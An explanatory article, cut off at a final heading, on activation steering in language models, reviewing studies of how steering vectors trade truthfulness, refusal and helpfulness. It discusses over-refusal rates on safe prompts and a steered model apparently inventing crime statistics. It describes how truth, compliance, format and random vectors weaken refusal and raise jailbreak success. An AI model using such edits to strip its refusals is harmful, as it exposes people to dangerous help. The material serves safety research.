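# Trade-offs between truthfulness, refusal, harmful compliance and helpfulness when steering language models

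## What is activation steering, and which behaviours does it trade against each other?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. It doesn't change the prompt or the weights (the parameters learned in training). A short piece of code intercepts the activations partway through the computation and alters them before the computation continues. Removing the code restores the original model. Because the technique requires access to a model's internals, most published experiments use models whose weights anyone can download.

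Researchers have steered models to be more truthful, less toxic, less flattering to the user, and either more or less likely to refuse requests. Steering one of these behaviours usually changes others too. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested five steering methods on three small open models and found that every method caused substantial entanglement, meaning changes in behaviours other than the target. Steering models not to hallucinate (confidently state things that have no basis) also shifted their answers to political questions, by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another.

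### How a transformer carries information

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer of the model then reads this vector and adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because the layers pass results to one another through it and it does no processing itself. The stream has hundreds of coordinates per token in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

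Each layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head reads from the residual streams of earlier tokens and writes into the stream of the current one, so that a pronoun late in a sentence can pick up the meaning of a noun near its start. The second part, the feed-forward layer, works on each token separately. With x for the residual stream entering a layer, and leaving out a rescaling step, the whole update is:

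x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Because each layer adds to the stream, whatever enters it stays there until a later layer cancels it. A steering vector that an experimenter adds at layer 13 therefore reaches every later layer, just as if an earlier part of the model had produced it.

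The feed-forward layer contains neurons, typically four for each coordinate of the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of methods for finding and editing such components, describes a neuron as a pair of weight vectors. The first detects a pattern in the stream, and the strength of the match, after a nonlinear function, is the neuron's activation, h_j. Neuron j then adds h_j × w_j to the stream, where w_j is the second vector. The layer's output is the sum of these contributions.

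An experimenter can intervene on the residual stream between layers, on the outputs of chosen attention heads, or on chosen neurons. Some methods edit only the first few token positions, while others edit every position after the user's prompt.

### The basic edits

The commonest edit adds a steering vector, a direction in activation space associated with some behaviour:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation before the edit, v is the steering vector and α is the strength. A strength of zero leaves the model unchanged, and a negative strength steers it away from the behaviour. Fixed steering applies the same v and α to every input, while conditional steering, which was developed later, first checks the activations for information about the input.

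Neuron scaling multiplies instead of adding:

h_j' = αh_j

Here α is a scaling factor: one leaves the neuron unchanged, zero silences it, and anything above one amplifies it. Since the neuron writes h_j × w_j to the residual stream, scaling it changes the stream by (α − 1) × h_j × w_j. Neuron scaling is thus also a form of vector addition, but training has already fixed the direction, and the amount added depends on how active the neuron was. Scaling has no effect on inputs where the neuron is silent, whereas a steering vector added at fixed strength changes the residual stream by the same amount on every input.

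Steering can also remove a direction. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) lists this operation, called projection, alongside addition as a basic tool. Any activation splits into a part along v and a part at right angles to it, and projection deletes the part along v. The larger that part is, the more the activation changes. Afterwards, every activation has a component of zero along v.

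### Where a steering vector comes from

The usual recipe is the difference in means. The experimenter collects one set of texts that show the behaviour and another set that show its opposite, runs both through the model, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (mean activation of the first set) − (mean activation of the second set)

In an imaginary model whose activations have only two coordinates, three truthful answers produce the activations (3, 1), (5, 1) and (4, 4). Three false answers to the same questions produce (1, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 1), and the steering vector v is the difference between them, (3, 1). A new question produces the activation (1, 2). Steering at strength 0.5 moves it to (2.5, 2.5), and strength 1 moves it to (4, 3), close to the truthful average. Strength 3 moves it to (10, 5), far from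 every activation in either set.

Suppose the first coordinate tracks accuracy and the second tracks how hesitant an answer sounds. The truthful answers in this small sample also happened to be more hesitant, and averaging cannot separate two properties that vary together in the examples. The vector v therefore contains some hesitancy along with the accuracy, and adding it increases both.

Better examples reduce the problem. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) gave the model the same multiple-choice question twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once in the letter of the opposite answer. The two texts differ by a single token, so much of what they share cancels in the subtraction. Averaging over hundreds of pairs removes more of the noise. But the directions for two different behaviours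 can still overlap inside the model, and no choice of examples will prevent that.

Researchers choose the layer and strength by trial and error. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and found the largest effect around layer 13. Larger strengths made the model's open-ended writing worse, so they capped the strength. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found the same pattern across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, from talking like a pirate to manipulating the user. As strength rose from 1 to 20, expression of the behaviour typically climbed, peaked at a low or moderate setting and then fell. Coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout, so the useful range is narrow, and responses get worse even before the behaviour peaks.

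### A short history

The idea of activation steering came from image generation, where researchers had shown by 2016 that shifting activations along one direction adds a smile to a face. Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors for language models in 2022, but had to optimise each vector separately. Methods that needed less computation followed in 2023. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, shifted only the attention heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. This raised the score of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on a test of truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1%. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced activation addition, which needs only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". With a vector for weddings applied at the best layer, GPT-2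 XL mentioned weddings in more than 90% of its completions, against about 2% without it. Zou and colleagues named the wider field representation engineering and extended it to concepts including honesty, emotion and power-seeking. At the end of the year, Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition and tested it on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, then found that refusal in 13 open chat models depends largely on one direction, and took this as a sign of how brittle safety training is. But according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that a model represents the harmfulness of a request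 separately from the decision to refuse it.

### Four behaviours and how researchers test them

Truthfulness has the most exact definition of the four. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting a false statement. The benchmark of the same name has 817 questions on subjects where people often hold false beliefs, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. It checks answers only against the facts, so it measures truthfulness rather than honesty. Zou and colleagues define an honest model as one that asserts what it internally represents as true. By that definition, a misinformed model can be honest but untruthful.

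Refusal means declining to do what the user asks. It is appropriate for some requests but not others, so a good test needs both kinds. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones ("How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?") and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Refusing a safe prompt is called over-refusal. Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. An early Mistral 7B fully refused fewer than 1%, but it also complied with even the most unsafe requests. GPT-4 did better than either, fully refusing 6.4% of the safe prompts and failing to refuse only one unsafe prompt. All three models date from 2023, so these figures illustrate the test rather than the behaviour of current models. OR-Bench is another benchmark for over-refusal.

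Harmful compliance is substantive help with a harmful request. HarmBench, a standard collection of such requests, uses a classifier model to judge each response, and the attack success rate is the share of responses judged to have given the help. This rate and the refusal rate need not add up to 100%, because a model steered so hard that it produces gibberish neither refuses nor helps. Many studies detect refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", but Arditi and colleagues point out that this method cannot show whether the remaining text is coherent or harmful. StrongREJECT, a rival benchmark, grades how specific and convincing the help is.

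Helpfulness, the usefulness of a model on ordinary requests, has no single test. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use several. They have another model score responses to open-ended AlpacaEval instructions for fluency and relevance, use IFEval to check whether responses follow instructions exactly, and test knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. MMLU and IFEval measure capability, which is only part of helpfulness. A model can answer MMLU questions correctly and still be unable to stay on topic for three paragraphs. In the Llama 2 experiments, Panickssery and colleagues found that steering had no significant effect on MMLU, but they still had to limit its strength to preserve the quality of open-ended text.

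### When declining is a gain and when it is a loss

The table below sets out what it could mean to say that a steered model "refuses more". The first two rows use a contrast from XSTest, where "killing" a Python process means stopping a computer program. The last two rows add factual questions, which a model declines by abstaining, for example by answering "I don't know".

| Prompt | The model answers | The model declines |
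|---|---|---|
| Harmful request (how to kill a person) | Harmful compliance: a loss | Refusal: a gain |
| Harmless request (how to kill a Python process) | Help: a gain | Over-refusal: a loss |
| Factual question the model would get right | True and informative: a gain | Abstention: nothing false, but a good answer lost |
| Factual question the model would get wrong | Falsehood: a loss | Abstention: falsehood avoided, still no information |

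A single refusal rate adds together the first two entries in the right-hand column. In a hypothetical test of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, the model refuses 90 harmful and 5 harmless requests before steering, and 98 harmful and 40 harmless requests afterwards. Total refusals rise from 95 to 138, but only 8 of the 43 additional refusals are of harmful requests, and the other 35 are of harmless ones. Anyone who tested only the harmful requests would see an improvement and miss the loss of helpfulness.

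In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) steered models along 11 different directions and found that refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together in every case. The directions were derived from safety refusals, requests beyond a model's abilities, requests too vague to answer, and other cases. To test them, they sorted prompts by whether they were harmful or harmless and whether they were refused or answered, then took 50 from each of the four groups. This selection puts the unsteered model at 50% on both measures, so the absolute refusal rates are less informative than how they change under steering.

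Under TruthfulQA's definition, a model that replies "No comment" to all 817 questions is perfectly truthful, so Lin and colleagues score informativeness separately. Their best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged careful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. Nearly two thirds of its truthful answers were therefore uninformative. The human participant was truthful on 94% of the questions and both truthful and informative on 87%.

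Steering can therefore raise a truthfulness score just by making a model more reticent. Li and colleagues guard against this by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. A model that is truthful 90% of the time but informative only 50% of the time scores 45%, while one that is truthful 70% of the time and informative 90% of the time scores 63%. Siu and colleagues instead use a version of TruthfulQA in which the model chooses between one true and one false statement. This format doesn't reward abstaining, but it also can't show whether steering has made the model more likely to abstain.

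Li and colleagues also looked for a steering strength that improved truthfulness while changing little else. To do this, they tracked the KL divergence between the model's next-word predictions with and without the edit, which measures how far the whole distribution has moved. They found no theoretical argument for a best strength. They advised a higher strength for users who are extremely wary of false answers and a lower one where helpfulness also matters. A range of settings is therefore defensible, and one way to compare them is the Pareto frontier, the set of settings that no other setting beats on one measure without being worse on another.

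## Why does one intervention change several behaviours?

All of a model's behaviours depend on the same residual stream, so a steering vector meant to change one behaviour also reaches the layers that produce the others. To a first approximation, how much a second behaviour changes depends on the angle between the steering vector and the direction that tracks that behaviour.

### The overlap calculation

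Let r be a direction of length one that tracks some behaviour, such as refusal. An activation's position along r is the dot product h·r, which multiplies the two lists of numbers coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Steering replaces h with h + αv, so the new position is:

(h + αv)·r = h·r + α(v·r)

The activation moves along r by α(v·r), whatever its starting point. If v also has length one, v·r is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

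In an invented example, v has length one and makes the model's tone warmer, but it has a cosine of −0.3 with the refusal direction. For one harmful request, the log-odds of refusal are 3 plus twice the shift along r. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of refusing divided by the chance of not refusing, so zero means 50%.)

| Strength | Shift along the refusal direction | Log-odds of refusal | Chance of refusal |
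|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | +0.6 | 4.2 | 99% |
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 95% |
| 2 | −0.6 | 1.8 | 86% |
| 5 | −1.5 | 0 | 50% |

The first two units of strength lower the refusal rate by 9 percentage points and the next three lower it by 36, because small shifts in log-odds barely change a probability near 100%. A test at low strength can therefore make a side effect look negligible when it isn't. Low strengths have a larger effect on requests that the model only just refuses. If the log-odds had started at 1 instead of 3, strength 2 would have cut refusal from 73% to 45%. Steering can also make the model refuse harmless requests more often. At starting log-odds of −3, the model refuses 5% of the time, and steering away from warmth at strength −5 would raise that to 50%.

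The example assumes that refusal depends on a single direction and that later layers respond to a shift in the same way on every input. Neither assumption holds exactly in real models.

### Behaviour vectors that overlap with refusal

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested this account on vectors for behaviours other than refusal. They used contrastive activation addition to build nine vectors, for traits including sycophancy, hallucination, openness, willingness to coordinate with other AIs and opposition to LGBTQ rights. They applied each vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 in Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The models responded to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, either as written or inside one of two simple attack prompts that discourage refusal.

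Steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the vector and the model. On the plain requests the change was usually below 15 points, but with an attack prompt it often exceeded 30 for some behaviours. The overlap calculation would predict this difference if an attack prompt brings the model close to the point where it stops refusing, because the same shift then has a larger effect.

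A trait's meaning poorly predicted the side effects of steering towards it. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made models more compliant with harmful requests, which is easy to understand. But steering towards coordination with other AIs or opposition to LGBTQ rights made them less compliant.

The angle between a behaviour vector and the model's refusal direction was a much better guide to the vector's effect on attack success. Li and colleagues extracted each model's refusal direction by contrasting its activations on harmful and harmless requests, then measured the cosine between that direction and each behaviour vector. Vectors that increased attack success tended to point against the refusal direction, and those that reduced attack success tended to point along it. Under one attack prompt, the cosine accounted for at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects in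 five of the six models, but it had no predictive value in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B. Under the other attack prompt and on the plain requests, it accounted for between 61% and 98% in all six models. Each figure rests on only nine vectors, but the pattern recurs across models and prompts. Reversing the sign of the steering also roughly reversed its effect on attack success, as the formula predicts.

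To find out whether the overlap causes the effect, the researchers removed it. They subtracted from each vector its component along the refusal direction:

v' = v − (v·r)r

The new vector is at right angles to r, so the formula predicts no movement along r at the layer where it is added. With this vector, the average change in attack success shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model, so movement along r at that layer cannot fully explain the side effect. In Qwen2.5 14B under one of the attack prompts, for example, the change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

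The cosine thus predicts the side effect well, although the component it measures causes only a modest part of that effect. Li and colleagues offer two reasons. First, refusal may occupy several directions. A vector that overlaps with the measured direction would then probably overlap with its neighbours too, and removing one component would leave the others in place. Second, later layers may rebuild the missing component from what remains.

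Refusals of harmless requests changed in the same way. Increasing the strength of a self-awareness vector, which points strongly against the refusal direction, reduced over-refusal in the Qwen models, while the vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights increased it sharply. Tests of general knowledge would not have shown most of these changes. MMLU scores moved by no more than 3.2 points in four of the models, but by up to 8.5 points in Llama 2 7B and 12.3 in Qwen2.5 7B.

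### Vectors with almost no overlap

Steering can increase harmful compliance even when the vector has little overlap with the refusal direction, so that overlap can't be the only cause. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered Llama, Qwen and Falcon models with random vectors, which have no intended meaning. The models complied with none of the 100 JailbreakBench requests without steering, but the compliance rate rose to between 1% and 13% with it, depending on the model and the request.

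They then tried 1,000 "features" from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a model's activations as combinations of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Unlike random vectors, many features correspond to a recognisable concept, so researchers often use them for steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, the features produced harmful compliance 4.6% of the time on average, the same rate as random vectors. Of the 1,000 features, 817 led the model to comply with at least one harmful request, and 353 with at least five. The features with the largest effects represented harmless concepts such as brand identity or listing options.

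The 30 most harmful features had an average cosine of 0.027 with the refusal direction. Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, positive or negative. The features therefore overlapped with refusal hardly more than random directions would. The steering strength in this test was 0.75 times the average activation length, so the shift along the refusal direction was only about 2% of that length (0.75 × 0.027).

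The effects also varied too much across requests to fit a single shared direction. A shift along the refusal direction should weaken refusal of every harmful request, and the weakest refusals should fail first. But a feature that undermined refusal in one category of harm usually failed to do so in the others, and the most damaging feature affected only 35 of the 100 requests. Korznikov and colleagues did find weak signs of the expected order, since features that worked on the hardest categories were slightly more likely to work on the easier ones.

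One study concludes that steering interferes with the nonlinear computation that produces refusal. Its evidence is that random vectors did the most damage in the early and middle layers, where a model may still be computing whether to refuse, and much less in the late layers. This is suggestive, but the study did not identify the computation or show how a particular feature disrupts it.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. On plain harmful requests, the behaviour vectors tested by Li and colleagues changed attack success by an average of 1.5 to 4.2 points, depending on the model, close to the effect of random vectors. The very large changes came from combining an attack prompt with vectors that overlap strongly with refusal. Steering in almost any direction may therefore cause slight disruption, while vectors that line up with refusal may add a larger and more predictable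 effect. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, judges and scales of strength.

### Vectors that developers might actually use

Developers want models that refuse fewer harmless requests or produce output in a fixed format. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built vectors for both purposes from harmless data. The compliance vector came from 100 ordinary instructions, each paired with a refusal and a helpful reply. The format vector came from 400 instructions, with and without a request to answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data. They tested both vectors in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B.

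The vectors worked as intended. In Gemma 7B, for example, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the format vector raised the share of valid JSON from 69% to 81%. But both also increased harmful compliance on the 400 requests in HarmBench, without any attack prompt. In Llama 3 8B, the compliance vector raised harmful compliance from 2% to 38.5%. That model had refused only 2% of harmless requests before steering, so the vector could improve helpfulness by at most 2 points.

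A compliance vector is designed to steer a model away from refusal, so its effect on harmful requests is unsurprising. The format vector is more informative because JSON has nothing to do with safety, yet the vector raised harmful compliance in Llama 2 7B from 0% to 11.5%. Both vectors also made automated attacks more effective. In these attacks, a program keeps rewriting a harmful request until the model complies. One such attack succeeded 77% of the time against the original Llama 2 7B, 89% with the format vector and 95% with the compliance vector. The conference version of *Steering Externalities* extends the finding to vectors for truthfulness and reasoning.

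Xiong and colleagues explain these results partly by what happens at the start of a reply. They build on a hypothesis that Qi and colleagues put forward in 2024, according to which safety training mainly affects the first few tokens. A model that begins with an apology tends to continue refusing, while one that begins with a helpful phrase, or with the opening bracket of a JSON object, tends to continue helping. If y₁ is the opening of a reply to request x and y₂ is the rest, then:

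P(reply | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁)

A vector that changes the model's predictions for the opening tokens can change the whole reply, even if it hardly affects later predictions. This is consistent with the measured KL divergence between the steered and original models, which was largest over the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests, and then fell quickly. It could also explain why a vector for output format affects refusal, since a reply that must start with a bracket can't start with "I'm sorry".

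Steering also changed how the models represented requests. A linear classifier could separate harmful from harmless requests by their activations, which suggests that a model might refuse or comply depending on whether a score w·h passes a threshold. Steering changes that score by α(w·v), which is the overlap formula with a harmfulness direction, w, in place of the refusal direction. In a two-dimensional map of activations from a late layer, the compliance vector moved 61% of harmful requests to the harmless side of the boundary, and the format vector moved 58%.

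If the model represents harmfulness and refusal along separate directions, as Zhao and colleagues found, a vector that doesn't overlap with the refusal direction could still weaken refusal by making requests look harmless. That would help explain why removing the refusal component left most of the side effect. But the evidence is only correlational, because the researchers did not test whether moving the requests back across the boundary would restore refusal. It also relies on maps that distort the distances between points.

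Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, but newer models are also susceptible. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found that vectors from fine-tuning on one narrow task led Qwen3.5 27B to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

### Side effects beyond refusal

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu and colleagues cover a much wider range of behaviours, using 18 datasets grouped into nine "perspectives": refusal, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviours, reasoning, epistemic integrity and normative judgement. The social behaviours are flattering the user, favouring the developer's own products, claiming human traits and trying to prolong the conversation. Epistemic integrity includes TruthfulQA, and normative judgement covers moral dilemmas and political opinions.

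The researchers steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on five of the nine perspectives. They tried to reduce each kind of bias and hallucination, and suppressed refusal to test how robust it is. Two of their five methods remove a direction from the activations, and the other three add one. After each intervention, they measured the effect on the target behaviour and on all the other behaviours.

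Each test produces a score between 0 and 1. With b for the score before steering and s for the score afterwards, the two measures are:

Effectiveness = average of (s − b) / (1 − b) over the target datasets

Entanglement = √(average of (s − b)² over all other datasets)

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. If the maximum score is 1, raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 gives an effectiveness of 0.5. Entanglement is the root mean square of the changes in the other scores. Squaring prevents gains and losses from cancelling out and gives more weight to large changes. Entanglement is 5 points if four other scores each change by 5 points, but 10 points if one changes by 20 and the other three don't change. Because unintended improvements also raise entanglement, a high value means that an intervention is imprecise, but not necessarily harmful.

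Social behaviours and normative judgement changed most, whichever behaviour the researchers steered. Average entanglement for these two exceeded 10 points in Llama 3.1 8B and was about 5 points in the other models. In the worst case, a score for social behaviour fell by 76%. Suppressing refusal made models flatter users more and try harder to keep them talking. It also reduced scores on moral dilemmas by up to 26%. These losses were severe in Llama 3.1 8B but almost absent in Qwen2.5 7B.

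Reasoning scores changed least, with entanglement below 2 points in every case. The test format may be one reason. The reasoning questions are multiple choice, so a change in the model's activations affects the score only if it changes the selected answer, whereas the social tests use open-ended replies that another model grades. Format can't be the whole explanation, because the tests of morality and political opinion also have fixed answers and their scores changed a lot.

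The political results are the clearest sign that side effects depend on the model. Siu and colleagues steered all three models against intrinsic hallucination (contradicting the text they were given) and asked them to agree with either a left-leaning or a right-leaning statement. Both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated less, but Gemma moved to the left of its baseline and Llama moved to the right. In the overlap formula, v·r for a political direction would be positive in one model and negative in the other. Siu and colleagues did not measure those cosines, and noise may explain some of the change. Language models tend to lean left on this test, so a model that answered more randomly would appear to move right. That could explain part of Llama's shift but would not readily explain Gemma's.

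Different methods used for the same goal in the same model can also have different side effects. Siu and colleagues used two methods to reduce extrinsic hallucination (claims that neither the prompt nor the training data supports) in Llama 3.1 8B. Contrastive activation addition made intrinsic hallucination worse, while steering along the main axis of variation in the activations reduced it. At least some of the entanglement therefore comes from the particular vector and how it is applied, rather than from reducing extrinsic hallucination itself.

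The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, so these figures are a limited guide to larger systems. Replies also stopped after 64 tokens. A model scored the social behaviours, and its scores agree only moderately with human judgements, so the researchers recommend reading them as trends.

### Which explanations have causal evidence?

Shared directions have the strongest support as an explanation, because Li and colleagues changed the overlap and saw the effect change. However, removing one shared direction left 75% to 89% of the average side effect in place, so their experiment supports only a partial explanation. Some of the rest may come from other directions or from shared components, such as attention heads that contribute to both hallucination and refusal.

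Even when two directions clearly overlap, the reason may vary. The examples used to build the vector may have mixed two properties, like accuracy and hesitancy in the earlier invented example. The behaviours themselves may also have something in common. Sycophancy and harmful compliance, for example, both involve giving users what they ask for, and a model may represent that tendency only once.

Superposition is a third possible source of overlap. On this hypothesis, a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable. In two dimensions, only two directions can be at right angles to each other. Three features can be spread evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart, but each pair then has a cosine of −0.5, so pushing an activation one unit along one feature moves it half a unit backwards along each of the others. In a space with thousands of dimensions,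 huge numbers of directions can be nearly at right angles. Each overlap is then tiny, but a strong steering vector disturbs very many features at once.

Siu and colleagues offer superposition as the simplest explanation of their results, but only as a hypothesis. It would explain why side effects differ between models, since each model would arrange its features differently. Confirming it would require isolating the overlapping features behind a particular side effect and showing that the steering vector acts on them. So far, the theory of superposition rests mainly on toy models.

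The remaining explanation is that steering pushes activations outside the range that later layers were trained to handle. This fits the random vectors best, because they have no systematic overlap with anything. The steering was also strong. A random vector is almost at right angles to any given activation, so adding one 0.75 times as long turns the activation by about 37 degrees and makes it 25% longer. Siu and colleagues normally rejected any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much, as measured by KL divergence. When they dropped this check, entanglement often more than doubled for refusal and hallucination steering, as we would expect if large departures from normal activations cause side effects. But dropping the check also allowed stronger steering, which would increase the effect of any overlap too.

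Other results count against this explanation. At the strength that weakened refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, Korznikov and colleagues found that MMLU accuracy fell by less than 1%. If the activations were out of range, this damaged refusal much more than the ability to answer exam questions. The explanation fits the behaviour vectors even less well. Pushing activations too far should do damage in either direction, but Li and colleagues found that steering in the opposite direction roughly reversed the effect. A direct test would compare vectors that have the same overlap and length but differ in whether they keep activations within their normal range. Without such a test, the out-of-range explanation remains plausible for random vectors but has no causal evidence.

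## What happens to refusal when a model is steered towards truthfulness?

Steering a model towards truthfulness has made it help with more harmful requests in some experiments and stop answering harmless factual questions in others. These side effects seem to conflict, but both appear with the same method, inference-time intervention (ITI), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023.

### How inference-time intervention works

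ITI was developed because LLaMA 7B seemed to hold correct information that didn't reach its output. On TruthfulQA, a simple classifier that read the model's activations could tell true answers from false ones, with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than that of the model's own answers.

To find where that information sits, Li and colleagues joined each TruthfulQA question to its listed true and false answers, which gave 5,918 question-and-answer pairs. They ran every pair through the model and recorded each attention head's output at the last token. For each head they then trained a probe, a classifier of this form:

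P(answer is true) = sigmoid(θ·x)

Here x is the head's output, θ is a list of learned weights, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. The researchers trained the probes on four fifths of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The probes for many heads did no better than guessing, while the best probe classified 83.3% of the test pairs correctly.

They next ranked the heads by probe accuracy and kept the best. For LLaMA 7B, they settled on 48 of its 1,024 heads. Steering all the heads improved truthfulness less.

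While the model writes, ITI shifts the output of each selected head:

x' = x + ασv

The vector v is the difference between a head's mean outputs for true and false answers, scaled to length one. ITI shifts the head's output along v by the strength α times σ, the standard deviation of the output along v, so more variable heads are shifted further. Li and colleagues chose an α of 15 for LLaMA 7B, which moves each selected head's output by 15 standard deviations, far outside its usual range. For a head with a σ of 0.2, this is a shift of 3 units. Each head's shift is the same for every token of every answer, so ITI is a form of fixed steering.

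In the first experiments, steering towards truthfulness also made answers less informative. As steering strength increased, the combined score for truthful and informative answers rose and then fell, and the model answered "I have no comment" more often. In Vicuna, an early chat model, ITI raised the share of truthful answers from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%. Since the combined score is the truthful share multiplied by the informative share, the informative share must have dropped from about 93% to 84%. In Alpaca it dropped only from about 99% to 98%.

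Li and colleagues also used their TruthfulQA vectors to steer LLaMA 7B on three other sets of factual questions, and multiple-choice accuracy rose by 1.5 to 4.7 points. None of these tests involved harmful requests.

### Truth steering and harmful compliance

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3 8B Instruct towards truthfulness with ITI and with TruthX, then tested it on harmful requests. TruthX trains an autoencoder, a network that encodes activations and then reconstructs them, to represent a text's meaning separately from its truthfulness. It then edits only the truthfulness part. TruthX's developers reported an average gain of 20% on TruthfulQA across 13 models.

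Both methods made Llama 3 8B more truthful on TruthfulQA, but they also raised its attack success rate on StrongREJECT and on AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 judged the responses.

The researchers repeated the ITI test on three Llama 2 chat models. With ITI, the 7B model complied with 26.0% of AdvBench requests, the 13B model with 8.9% and the 70B model with 20.6%. They list no unsteered rates for these models, but Xiong and colleagues found in *Steering Externalities* that unsteered Llama 2 7B complied with none of the HarmBench requests, so most of the 26.0% is probably due to ITI.

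Mahmoud and colleagues also built a truth vector of their own, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights alone. The smallest possible add-on has rank one and contributes:

(a·x)b

Here a and b are learned vectors, and the add-on's output is a multiple of b for any input x. The researchers trained the add-on in Llama 3 8B to give wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, which made b a direction for hallucination, and then steered the model in the opposite direction. At the strongest of five settings, accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA questions rose from 14.4% to 26.1%, while attack success on AdvBench rose from 0.8% to 74.8%. Both measures changed little at the two weakest settings and rose substantially at the other three.

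An increase of 74 points is too large to dismiss as the general disruption that any steering can cause. The random vectors that Korznikov and colleagues tested produced harmful compliance of 1% to 13%. But the steering strengths in the two studies aren't comparable, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test random vectors of equal strength, which would have shown whether general disruption explains the increase.

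Losing some refusals might do no harm, because models also refuse sensitive questions that people ask for good reasons. Mahmoud and colleagues give the example of a question about race and crime, which an ordinary aligned model refuses and a truth-seeking one answers with statistics. Such questions can't explain the main result, since AdvBench and StrongREJECT test harmful requests. The example also shows that a model can answer without being truthful. The six crime rates in the answer all end in 44.6 or 44.9, which suggests that the model made them up.

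### Heads that affect both hallucination and refusal

To find out why truth steering weakens refusal, Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much each attention head in Llama 3 8B contributes to wrong answers. They gave the model a question with one right and one wrong option, silenced a single head by multiplying its output by zero, and recorded how far the log-probability of each option fell:

I_right = log P(right) − log P_silenced(right)

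I_wrong = log P(wrong) − log P_silenced(wrong)

C = I_wrong − I_right

If C is positive, silencing the head lowers the probability of the wrong answer relative to the right one, so the head normally supports the wrong answer. Suppose the full model gives the wrong option a probability of 70% and the right option 30%, and silencing one head changes these to 40% and 60%. Then I_wrong is log(0.7/0.4), or 0.56, and I_right is log(0.3/0.6), or −0.69. C is the difference, 1.25, so this is a hallucination head.

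The same calculation identifies refusal heads when the question is replaced with a harmful request and the two options with a refusal and a harmful reply. The calculation used 800 TruthfulQA questions to find the hallucination heads and 157 StrongREJECT requests to find the refusal heads.

The two groups of heads overlapped notably, and steering with the truth vector reduced the influence of both. In the unsteered model, suppressing the 20 leading heads in the overlap and raising the relative contribution of the other heads significantly increased attack success.

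This experiment shows that the shared heads matter for refusal, but not that truth steering weakens refusal by acting on them. A better test would apply the truth vector while holding those heads at their normal values, and check whether the model still refuses.

The overlap is also hard to judge. Mahmoud and colleagues give no count of the shared heads, and some overlap would occur by chance. Two random sets of 200 heads, drawn from the 1,024 in Llama 3 8B, would share about 39. The choice of requests may also have inflated the overlap, because the truth vector had already broken the model's refusal on all 157. Some shared heads may simply help the model handle multiple-choice questions, since it answered both kinds of question by choosing A or B.

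### Fine-tuning that protects refusal

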